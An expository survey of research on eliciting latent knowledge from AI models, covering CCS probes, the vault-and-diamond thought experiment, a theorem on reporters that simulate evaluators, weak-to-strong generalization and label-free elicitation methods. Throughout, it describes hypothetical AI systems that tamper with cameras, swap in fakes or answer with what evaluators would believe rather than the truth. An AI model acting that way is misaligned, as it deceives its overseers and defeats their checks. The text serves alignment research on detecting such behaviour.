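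One of these harder datasets asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. The best direction did no better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the strongest activations and saw that the direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. For a story about a host who serves dinner, it put "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second direction on the list was right 70 percent of the time, so the model probably represented plausibility, but less prominently than pleasantness.

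Some researchers still treat CCS's output as a measure of belief. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses the same two losses and says the resulting probability can be interpreted as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. Low loss cannot justify that interpretation, because a probe for any other labeling could have the same loss.

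### Whether the rivals are few enough to list

Collin Burns, who led the original work, acknowledged in 2022 that CCS might find what a human would say instead of what the model believes, but he expected this problem to be manageable. He argued that a very capable model would consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth, because tracking the opinions of every possible person on every question would not be useful. Researchers could find one such feature, then search for another unrelated to it, and repeat until the list was complete. Picking out the right feature would take three bits of information if the list had eight entries, and ten bits if it had 1,024.

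He also suggested how to get those bits without labels. On questions too hard for people, a feature that tracks human opinion should indicate uncertainty, while one that tracks a more capable model's beliefs should indicate confidence. The confidence loss already favors the second feature. If people were undecided about 40 of the 1,000 questions, a probe for their opinion would output 0.5 for both versions of each. Its loss on each of those questions would be 0.25, which adds 0.01 to the average. A probe for the model's own beliefs could avoid that loss if the model knew the answers. Once researchers had used these 40 questions to identify the right feature, they could also use it on the questions in F.

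This is a good idea if human opinion is the only rival and the model has more information than people do. But the test selects for confidence rather than accuracy, so it would accept a feature that tracked an overconfident commentator's opinions and reject one that tracked the model's uncertainty. The questions in F don't help to separate the candidates either, because people's answers there can be as confident as the model's, as when the diamond is missing but the camera shows a perfect picture of it.

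Farquhar and colleagues disagree that the list would be short. They think a model would predict internet text better if it represented the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous individuals, as well as various superstitions. Any of these could satisfy the same consistency requirements as the model's own knowledge. They expect more capable models to be better at simulating such beliefs, which would lengthen the list.

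A commenter on Burns's proposal gave a mathematical reason to expect a very long list. Suppose a model stores ten unrelated facts, each along its own dimension, with a value of +1 for the statement and −1 for its negation. A probe can give each dimension a weight of +1 or −1, and every choice of weights produces consistent answers. Ten facts therefore allow 2^10, or 1,024, consistent probes, and each additional fact doubles the number. Another commenter replied that a model of limited size can't have that many separate features. Both can be right, because a probe may combine several features that the model stores separately.

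Most of these combinations are as arbitrary as grue, and nothing suggests that a model uses them. The commenter thought that a realistic model would store facts in groups, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects. A probe could then follow truth on one group of facts and a party's opinion on another. Researchers would need to exclude these mixtures before they could make a short list, and consistency does not exclude them.

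### Stricter requirements

Burns and colleagues used only negation as a consistency requirement and suggested adding others later. Truth obeys many others. For example, if a conjunction is true, both of its parts are true, and if the diamond is in a robber's pack, it is not on the pedestal. Because such requirements relate different questions, they can exclude labelings that negation allows. They can also separate truth from its exact opposite. "Cats are mammals and 7 is prime" is true only if both parts are true, but under the opposite labeling, it would count as true if either part were false.

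Logical requirements can count against B, because people do not always notice when their beliefs conflict. Suppose the evaluators have established that a shop across town is selling the diamond with serial number 12. They also see a diamond on the vault's camera and conclude that the vault's diamond is safe, without noticing that the vault's diamond is number 12. Because a diamond cannot be in two places, no consistent labeling can mark both beliefs as true. If researchers trust the checked fact about the shop, they can infer that the diamond in the vault is a fake, even though every evaluator believes otherwise.

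The requirements do not, however, rule out errors that fit together. The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe takes all its answers from what a person would conclude. If that person reasons according to the laws of probability, as their example assumes, the answers are consistent. When a robber has taken the diamond but a tampered camera still shows a perfect picture of it, the simulator will say, consistently but falsely, that the diamond is on the pedestal, that the robber's pack is empty and that nobody has tampered with the camera.

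According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary, Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that the consistency properties of knowledge cannot by themselves guarantee that a method has found truth. They also found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. For example, a careful novel's statements about who lives where can obey every law of logic although none of the characters exists. If the questions are logically independent, each of the 2^100 labelings that pass the checks describes a possible world, and logic alone cannot show which one is ours.

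Later methods have added requirements that are not purely logical. Schouten and Bloem describe a method by Belrose and colleagues that also requires a probe to give the same answer for a statement and its paraphrase. This could exclude a probe that depends on particular words, such as one that checks whether "positive" appears twice. It would be less likely to exclude B, because people who believe a statement will usually believe a paraphrase of it.

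Laurito and colleagues sort the activations into clusters and normalize each cluster separately. This should help with "Banana" and "Shed". If the two words form separate clusters, normalization gives the "positive" and "negative" versions the same average score within the "Banana" cluster, so a linear probe can no longer call every "positive" version there true and every "negative" one false. Laurito and colleagues report that this made CCS more accurate in various settings. To exclude B this way, the clusters would have to separate the questions that fool people from those that do not, and a method without labels is not guaranteed to find that division. Wen and colleagues' method, which does not use a probe, looks for a set of answers that predict each other well and combines this with logical consistency.

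Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalizing a reporter for inconsistent answers across different inputs. This goes further because it compares answers that rest on different evidence. Suppose the vault has two cameras and a thief fools only one of them. Developers could ask about the same moment twice, attaching the reporter once to a predictor that receives the first camera's footage and once to one that receives the second's. A human simulator would say the diamond is safe in one case and gone in the other, while a direct translator would give the same answer both times if both predictors had worked out what happened. The penalty would then favor the direct translator without anyone having to know where the diamond is.

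The penalty could also punish an honest reporter, since one predictor may have less information than the other. If the thief fools both cameras, the human simulator answers "safe" both times and incurs no penalty. Developers could add a third camera, but a reporter could learn to answer as people would after seeing the footage from all three. Its answers would be consistent about every theft but wrong about any that no camera reveals.

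## Whether better checking can separate the two labelings

A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake knows about the swap even if the evaluators don't. An optimist could therefore say that researchers only need to find people who know the answers to some of the questions in F, the fooled set, because those people's labels would refute B.

In the 1,000-question example, the evaluators would believe the wrong answer to 30 of the questions they can't check. Suppose an insider knows the right answer to 10 of those 30 and adds them to the 900 existing labels. T matches all ten and B matches none. If each label has a 1 percent chance of being wrong by accident, the ten new labels favor T over B by 99^10, or about 9 × 10^19 to 1.

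Another labeling, B₁, gives the answers that evaluators would believe if they also knew what the insider knows. B₁ and T both match all 910 labels but differ on the other 20 questions in F. The insider's labels refute B, but they don't change the odds between T and B₁.

Christiano and colleagues examine this problem under three ways of getting better labels. They treat research as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible situation where that strategy would produce a bad reporter.

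### An operator who labels her own tricks

The builder first asks a trusted person to run the vault by hand and try to fool observers. The operator, rather than the observers, then writes the labels.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9 to make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. An observer studies the footage and the operator's commands, thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the same answer, which is wrong according to the operator's label. The operator knows the diamond is gone because she chose the commands for their effect. Similarly, someone who encrypts a message knows what it says, but an equally clever observer might never work it out.

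The breaker replies with a reporter that uses the same concepts as a person but reasons much more thoroughly. It checks all 100 weaknesses, notices number 9 and reports the theft. It might miss a trick that the predictor also missed, but the direct translator would miss it too, because it reports what the predictor has worked out. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor did recognize the trick, a reporter that reasons as well as it can in human terms would also find it. No training case would then favor the direct translator.

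The two reporters differ when a trick depends on something that no person understands. For example, the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory through an undiscovered effect in its transistors. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the thorough reasoner would not. The operator's labels can't cover such a case, because she could have produced the effect only by accident and would have been as surprised as the observers.

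### Assistants that extend human knowledge

The builder next proposes teaching people what they are missing. AI assistants could suggest hypotheses, design experiments and explain the results until the operator understands the transistor effect well enough to use it and label what happens. A reporter limited to today's science would then get that label wrong.

Researchers have proposed safeguards in case the assistants mislead people. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a system divides a task into parts small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such safeguards work, but object to the resources required.

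Gradient descent changes a predictor in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not anyone understands the change. Science proceeds by steps that people understand, so it may need far more computing power to reach the same knowledge. For example, a successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein shapes, might need much less computing power to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

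Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computing power, and developers are willing to use 10 more to make it honest. If explaining everything the predictor has learned would take 1,000 units, people will understand only part of it. The breaker's new reporter gives the answers that people would believe after doing as much science as 10 units allow. Christiano and colleagues insist that the extra computation be small because they want to remove the economic incentive to build the dishonest version. They admit that a builder might be able to show that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can with a similar amount of computation, but they do not know how the argument would go.

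### Adopting the model that predicts best

If gradient descent learns more efficiently than science, people could use it to improve their own picture of the world, which is the idea behind *imitative generalization*. The method searches over many possible changes to people's beliefs about how the world works. For each change, a trained system estimates how well people would predict the vault's footage if they accepted it. The search selects the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. People then use the improved picture to operate the vault and write labels.

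The builder hopes the search will add an account of transistors and leave concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" alone. But the best model for predicting footage may not contain those concepts. People who adopted it could predict exactly what the camera would show but be unable to tell whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The model might also keep the word "diamond" and change its meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

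Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. The code would predict everything we see, but we would have to work out which parts of it correspond to people and diamonds. They think the right correspondence might be obvious once found, and that finding it might take years instead of the tens of thousands of years we would need to discover the code ourselves. But they could not say how people would recognize it in every case. A search for any correspondence that fits the labels might return a human simulator again.

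With invented numbers for how many of the 30 questions each improvement resolves, the exchange looks like this:

| Who writes the labels | Rival that fits all the labels | Questions the rival gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People watching the footage | What those people would believe | 30 |
| A person who operated the vault | What a thorough reasoner with human concepts would believe | 20 |
| An operator with AI assistants | What people would believe after all the science they can afford | 8 |
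| An operator with the best model she can still use to talk about diamonds | What people would believe if they used that model | 3 |

Better checking brings the rival closer to T, but the rival doesn't become T unless the labelers can answer every question. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a case where they can't. The camera and controls have been cut off from the world and connected to a convincing simulation, so nothing anyone does afterwards reveals the tampering. The center suspects that better data will not solve this, and that training probably has to depend on the reporter's internal structure as well as its answers.

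### The weather reporter

Each of these counterexamples deals with one strategy. Friedl and colleagues prove a more general result using *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayesian networks that also include an agent's decisions and the score the agent is trained to maximize. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

Their example is an AI system that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Each report gives the temperature, the rainfall and the wind speed, but does not mention whether the sun was shining. The arrows are:

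sunshine → temperature, rainfall, wind speed

temperature, rainfall, wind speed, question → answer

temperature, rainfall, wind speed, question, answer → score

No arrow leads from sunshine to the answer, because the system has no measurement of sunshine. The developers don't have one either, so they can't check answers against it, and no arrow leads from sunshine to the score.

A variable is *observable* for an agent if an arrow leads from it directly into the agent's decision, and *latent* otherwise. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable for Johann Galle in 1846, when he found it with a telescope. Better checking can likewise make latent variables observable for evaluators. But an AI system may know more about a latent variable than people do even when both have the same evidence. For example, a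 drone may work out the shapes around it from laser measurements that its owner also receives but cannot interpret.

In this framework, an agent is a rule for answering under any conditions, such as a different climate or a broken instrument. It is *robustly capable* if it gets the highest possible expected score under all of them. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows zero, but the developers check answers about wind against another station. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

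Honesty again means giving the answer the agent considers most probable. If the agent assigns a probability of 60 percent to sunshine and 20 percent each to rain and fog, the honest answer is "sunny".

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues' theorem about error-free training assumes that the score rewards answers matching the evaluator's best guess, and that training does not favor any agent that is robustly capable under the training conditions over another. If the evaluator's guess is wrong under some other conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

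Suppose the evaluators judge sunshine from the temperature alone, while the agent also sees the rainfall. In the training climate, the sun shines on every day above 15 degrees and on no others, so the evaluators are always right. In a hotter country, the sun shines on only seven out of ten such days, and it rains on the other three. "Sunny" is still the best guess from the temperature, so the evaluators get the rainy warm days wrong.

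Suppose an agent understands both the weather and the evaluators perfectly, and tries to match the evaluators in every climate. In the training climate, matching them is the same as being right, so no agent can get a higher score. If nothing in training favors one top-scoring agent over another, it may produce this one. In the hotter country, the agent will say "sunny" on warm, rainy days even though it knows the sun isn't shining.

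The general proof has the same structure. It compares a score for giving the most probable answer with a score for agreeing with the evaluator, and shows that the same behavior maximizes both during training. An agent that maximizes agreement under all conditions therefore passes training but fails wherever the evaluator is wrong.

Adding the hotter country to the training data does not help if the same evaluators write the labels. Their mistakes there are predictable, so the simulator would now score higher than an honest agent. If the evaluators learned to read the rain gauge, they would label those days correctly, but the theorem would still apply to them, and to any better-informed evaluators after them, as long as some other condition could mislead them.

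Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. This sets aside the problem of a model that has no concept of a diamond. The tie between honesty and simulation therefore doesn't depend on a mismatch of concepts, although a mismatch could make the two harder to separate.

### What the theorem leaves open

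The theorem shows that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about an agent's behavior can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. But it does not show that dishonesty is likely. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if it may produce either one *for all the developers know*. A strategy that produced an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000 would therefore be compatible with the theorem if the developers could not rule out the remaining case.

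A critic could also say that the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. If training may produce any agent with a perfect score, and the simulator has a perfect score, then training may produce the simulator. The diagrams are still useful because they show which assumption developers need to reject. To reject it, developers need a reason to think that their training favors honest agents over simulators with the same score.

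*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* suggests that answering correctly may in general be no harder to learn than predicting what humans think. But the earlier doubts about the complexity of translation and about errors in the labels still apply to a reporter attached to an existing predictor.

Developers can also use information about a model's internal structure, either by penalizing a reporter's complexity or by using probes. Mallen and Belrose (2023) found that probes could recover correct answers from models trained to make systematic errors, even on problems harder than those used to train the probes.

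The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking for the reasons behind a prediction. The predictor usually expects the camera to keep showing a diamond because diamonds stay where people put them. If researchers could explain this prediction in terms of the predictor's calculations, they could look for cases where it makes the same prediction for a different reason, such as tampering. They would not need to know whether the diamond is still there in those cases. But the center does not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and the post partly argues for finding one.

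### Interpretations that only fit the answers

A method that uses a model's internals has to determine what they mean, a problem *ELK Thought Dump* calls the heart of the matter. This problem leads to an objection that would apply even if training guaranteed that the reporter never misreported the predictor's conclusions.

Suppose the reporter uses a dictionary that links each word in a question to some part of the predictor, and faithfully reports what it finds there. The reporter still has to learn that dictionary in training. If the only evidence is the teacher's answers, training can't rule out any dictionary under which those answers are true.

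Suppose the predictor tracks a diamond on a pedestal and an egg in a box. A scrambled dictionary swaps "diamond" with "egg" and "pedestal" with "box", so it reads "the diamond is on the pedestal" as meaning that the egg is in the box. While both objects stay in place, the sentence is true under either the correct dictionary or the scrambled one. If a thief takes only the diamond, the sentence is still true under the scrambled dictionary, so one labeled example of this kind would rule that dictionary out.

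More labels also eliminate accidental matches. Suppose the predictor contains 10,000 yes-or-no variables that have nothing to do with the diamond, and each has an even chance of matching any given label. After 10 labels, about 10 of these variables will match all of them by luck. After 30 labels, the chance that any variable still does is about 1 in 100,000. Combinations of variables allow many more lucky matches, but a preference for simple dictionaries would help exclude those.

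A dictionary that fits the labels for a good reason is harder to exclude. If the predictor has a variable for what people will believe about the vault, the dictionary could link "the diamond is on the pedestal" to that variable. This dictionary would fit every correct label, and if the evidence ever misled the teacher, it would fit the labels better than the right dictionary. The reporter would then produce labeling B, because it would accurately report the predictor's prediction of what people will believe instead of whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

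A still more flexible reporter could work out what the teacher would say and then choose a dictionary that makes it true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation, so being true under some interpretation is too weak a standard. The theorem does not show that a given predictor contains a suitable interpretation or that training would find it.

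One proposed solution is for the teachers to look inside the predictor. Experts in interpreting neural networks would describe what its parts represent, starting with small ones, and the reporter would learn to give the same descriptions. They could also follow the predictor's concepts from the start of training. We know what "Neptune" refers to partly because people gave the name to a particular planet in 1846 and passed it on. Similarly, developers about to train the predictor on pictures of cats can watch for the part that begins to respond to cats.

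This would encourage the reporter to use the predictor's structure. But the experts are another group of evaluators with their own fooled set, and the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes they made. The approach would help most if the experts could understand the predictor's calculations in the cases where the camera misleads everyone else.

### How small the fooled set has to be

Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe any possible case, however unlikely, in which it would clearly fail. They worry that a method that works for human-level AI systems might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also think looking for a solution to the worst case may be easier, because researchers can test ideas on simple examples without waiting for experiments.

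A more practical view is that better checking only needs to make F small enough. Christiano and colleagues describe two hopes that people with this view tend to hold. One is that the problem turns out to be easy, for example because reporters trained on easy questions also answer hard ones honestly. The other is that people can rely on weaker AI systems, supervised by methods such as debate, until those systems help find a lasting solution. Both hopes concern the systems people build in practice, so a contrived counterexample does not refute them.

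The acceptable number of mistakes depends on how people use the answers. A reporter that gets 3 of the 1,000 questions wrong is 99.7 percent accurate, which is good enough for many purposes, such as satisfying someone's curiosity. But the mistakes matter much more in the vault, because its AI searches for plans that people will approve of.

Suppose the AI considers 1,000 plans. Seven protect the diamond, 3 replace it with a fake that would fool even the best-informed evaluators, and the other 990 visibly fail. A reporter that follows those evaluators judges 99.7 percent of the plans correctly. But it approves ten plans, and if the AI picks one of these at random, it loses the diamond 30 percent of the time. If 30 plans could fool the evaluators, as in the original example, the AI would lose the diamond 81 percent of the time (30 out of 37). Better checking reduces the danger considerably,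 but the reporter's overall accuracy makes the remaining danger look much smaller than it is.

Developers could avoid this by not using AI systems that choose plans people cannot follow, but Christiano and colleagues expect strong incentives to use such systems if they work well. The case for a worst-case standard is therefore strongest for systems that search widely for plans that win approval, and weaker for systems that only answer questions. Christiano and colleagues also argue that, even without a complete solution, researchers can use knowledge of how a training strategy could fail to decide what to measure in real models.

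## Which labeling trained models extend to unchecked questions

Truth and evaluator belief fit the correct labels on checked questions equally well, but each training run still produces a probe or reporter that answers the unchecked questions in one particular way. Researchers can find out which labeling it has extended by training it on questions where two labelings agree, then testing it against withheld answers to questions where they differ.

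### Probes on models that learned to answer wrongly

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* applied this design in 2023 to eight language models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. The researchers *fine-tuned* the models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. They used twelve datasets, each with two possible answers per question. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it contained the name Bob. (This Alice is not the character whose opinions misled CCS.) In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "32 + 45 = 87" true and "32 + 45 = 77" false.

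The researchers then trained probes on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested them on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. The model answers Alice's questions correctly, so the labels fit a probe for truth and a probe for the model's output equally well, but the two probes' answers differ on Bob's questions.

The study scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's mistaken answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. On Bob's questions, this probe therefore mostly tracked the truth rather than the model's output.

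Probes on the middle layers usually followed truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. A good score on Alice's questions did not reliably show which one a probe followed. The researchers proposed using the earliest layer where a probe scores nearly as well on Alice's questions as it does at the best layer. The rule needs no answers to Bob's questions to apply, but they proposed it after seeing that middle layers generalized better.

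CCS, which looks for consistent answers without using labels, recovered 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. A label-free method based on PCA fell from 54 to 36 percent. Learning from unlabeled questions is supposed to be the main advantage of these methods, but here it made them worse. Another advantage was that they rarely followed the model's output. Methods that did well on Alice's easy questions usually did well on Bob's hard ones too.

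The experiment favored truth in some ways. Fine-tuning had taught the models to give correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, so their activations were likely to contain those answers. A probe trained on the correct answers to Bob's questions recovered 98 percent of the gap, which confirms that they did. Bob's mistakes also followed simple rules that the models had learned during brief fine-tuning. A language model learns what people believe throughout its training on human text, so human mistakes may be much more prominent in it than Bob's were.

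### Students that copy their supervisor

Those probes learned from correct labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the labels contain systematic mistakes. (Collin Burns had also led the work on CCS.) They used a small language model in place of the human evaluators. After fine-tuning it on correct answers, they had it label new questions, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a much larger model on these labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The result of interest is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

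(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all the supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

Here B is the supervisor's labeling, and every training label follows it. In the earlier calculation, nine predictable mistakes in 900 labels were enough to favor B by about 10^18 to 1. These supervisors made far more mistakes, so one might expect the students to copy them completely.

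On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40 percent from supervisors closer to their own size. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, usually recovering about 10 percent.

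The students still copied some mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that, in many cases, students agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 85, at most 70 of those agreements can be on questions the supervisor got right, so the student must have copied at least 15 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

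Students copied their supervisors more as training went on. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even before it had seen every training example once. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but nobody can identify that moment without correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reached a similar conclusion mathematically. In its analysis, the main limits on the student are the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's errors.

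One remedy was a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language datasets from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, mostly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it was trained on. The extra term did not help on every dataset.

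Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they have more capacity to learn them. A plausible explanation is that T is more salient to a large model, which has already learned a lot about the subjects of the questions but not about how a particular small model goes wrong. It would therefore start out strongly biased toward T, and brief fine-tuning would not provide enough evidence to overcome that bias. In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students generalized better when the mistakes were harder to imitate.

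This explanation makes the results less reassuring about human evaluators. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, which would make human mistakes easy to imitate. They add that their own models had probably seen many of the test topics discussed online, so people had already supplied the right answers indirectly. They think both differences could make their results too optimistic.

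The experiments also suggest that fine-tuning on flawed labels can make the truth easier to find in a model's activations, although the researchers still needed correct answers to find it. On a selection of the language datasets, a linear probe trained on correct answers was right 72 percent of the time with the original model's activations. The same kind of probe was right 78 percent of the time after the researchers fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels, and 82 percent of the time with a model fine-tuned on correct answers.

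### Labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), Wen and colleagues' 2025 method, recovered the gender of blog authors from their posts without human labels. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from the others, then fine-tunes or prompts the model with them rather than training a probe.

Consider two statements: "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests". Suppose the dataset also contains the reverse of each. Logic requires a statement and its reverse to have different labels, but it does not connect the statement about honesty with the one about code. A language model does connect them. If the examples in its prompt mark the statement about honesty as true, the model will expect the one about correct code to be true as well. Wen and colleagues call this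 *mutual predictability*. They score a set of labels by

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where yᵢ is the label of question xᵢ, P is the probability that the model gives to that label after seeing the others, and α sets the weight of predictability against consistency. Without the second part, the search could give every question the same label, which would be very easy to predict.

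A dataset with 1,000 questions has too many possible labelings to try them all, so ICM improves one gradually. It starts with about eight randomly labeled questions and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a question, usually one with a logical connection to a question that already has a label.
2. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the other labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of relabeling the two questions and choose the one with the highest score.
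4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only with a certain probability, which is smaller for larger falls and declines as the search goes on.

Accepting an occasional fall in U helps the search escape labelings that no single change would improve. The search can also correct early mistakes by returning to questions it has already labeled. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, final accuracy dropped only moderately.

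The table gives the percentage of test questions that models answered correctly after fine-tuning or prompting with each kind of label, and the results of CCS probes on the same tasks. The reference labels are the correct answers, except in the helpfulness task, where they are the judgments of individual human annotators.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to math problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67 |
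| Judging answers that may repeat common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53 |
| Identifying which blog post a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 | not tested |

On the blog posts, the human annotators were right on only 60 percent of the test questions and 53.8 percent of the examples that the researchers used for prompting.

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial model. They used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a *reward model* (a model that predicts which response is better) on those labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained the same way with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding.

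Logical consistency mattered less than mutual predictability. Removing the consistency checks made results only moderately worse on the misconceptions task, although on the helpfulness task the search then almost always gave everything the same label. Wen and colleagues think mutual predictability is the main reason for their success, and that it may capture many connections between questions that nobody could write down as rules.

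### Why a coherent labeling need not be true

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of such methods. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to its own answers, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description in a code based on that model. This resembles measuring simplicity by program length, with the pretrained model in place of the programming language. A person can choose a programming language with a built-in word for green or for grue, but training has already fixed which concepts have short descriptions in the model's code.

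According to the theory, self-improvement succeeds if the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. This condition is hard to assess for the fooled set F, because a model could closely approximate what people write about those questions while poorly approximating the correct answers.

Mutual predictability can favor either labeling. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the model gives each label a probability of 0.90 when the other labels follow T and 0.91 when they follow B. Both labelings are free of contradictions, so the difference in U comes entirely from the first part of the formula. B's score is higher by

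α × 1,000 × ln(0.91/0.90) ≈ 11α,

and a search that maximized U would return B. The size of α does not matter, since it multiplies both scores. If the probabilities were the other way around, the search would return T by the same margin. ICM finds the labeling that is easier for the model to predict, and nothing in the procedure refers to truth except the wording of the prompt.

Wen and colleagues' experiment with poems about the sun, in which ICM did no better than chance, illustrates this. Labels that followed the hidden preference for the sun would have been consistent, and a model that saw enough of them might have learned the rule. But nothing led the search from the model's ordinary idea of a good poem to this rule. The salient concept in that experiment was just different from the one the researchers wanted, whereas in F it could be one that gives the right answer wherever anyone checks.

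The misconceptions task is more encouraging, because a model that labeled popular answers as true would do badly on it. However, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that the consistency check on this dataset may have revealed some of the answers. The check required two answers to the same question to have the same predicted label if their correct labels were the same, and different predicted labels if their correct labels were different. For example, one question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. If several different answers are all wrong, they must all get the same label. Only one city can be the biggest, so a model can infer that the answers are all false without knowing anything about the cities.

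Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labeled 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65 percent, then fell to about 60. Knowing when to stop the search would require an answer key, which someone who needs a label-free method does not have.

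Much simpler methods came close to ICM's reported results. In *bootstrapping*, the model labels some questions, the researchers put those labels in the prompt as examples, and the model labels the questions again. On the helpfulness task, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one percentage point of what correctly labeled examples achieved. The example may have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of answer to give. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that matching a few thousand correct labels on these datasets is not very hard. On the blog posts, they found that the model was right about 75 percent of the time with no examples. That is about 10 points higher than Wen and colleagues had reported, possibly because the prompts differed.

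This means that good results on ordinary datasets are weaker evidence of a special ability to find truth than they seemed, but it doesn't show that ICM finds evaluator belief. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the simple methods to work where some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong, and they call for datasets that test this.

### Three harder tests

Canavan and colleagues, who included most of the same researchers, built such datasets for a study published in February 2026. They argued that the usual tests are too easy because nothing in the data is more salient to the model than truth, about half of the training statements are true, and every question has a definite answer.

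They tested label-free methods based on prompts, such as bootstrapping, and on probes, such as CCS and PCA. For easy-to-hard generalization, they trained a probe on labeled statements such as "61 is larger than 54" and applied it to the harder tasks. All the methods used versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters.

The researchers tested salience by adding a distraction to math questions that each had one correct and one incorrect solution. The distraction was unrelated to which solution was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the solutions at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation points and other punctuation to one of the solutions changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing a solution's grammatical tense changed it by less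 than 2. The researchers suspect that salience explains the difference.

Other distracting features were already in the data, such as the political leaning of the statements mentioned earlier. In comments from news sites, the labels from nearly all the methods matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual content. The labels usually followed the more salient feature, regardless of which one the researchers had asked for.

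The second problem is that the cases people want to detect are often rare. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75 on the ranking measure used for the quirky models. The probe trained on number comparisons does not learn from these examples, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The label-free methods did poorly even when half the examples were malicious, which *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the study, attributes partly to salient features such as answer length.

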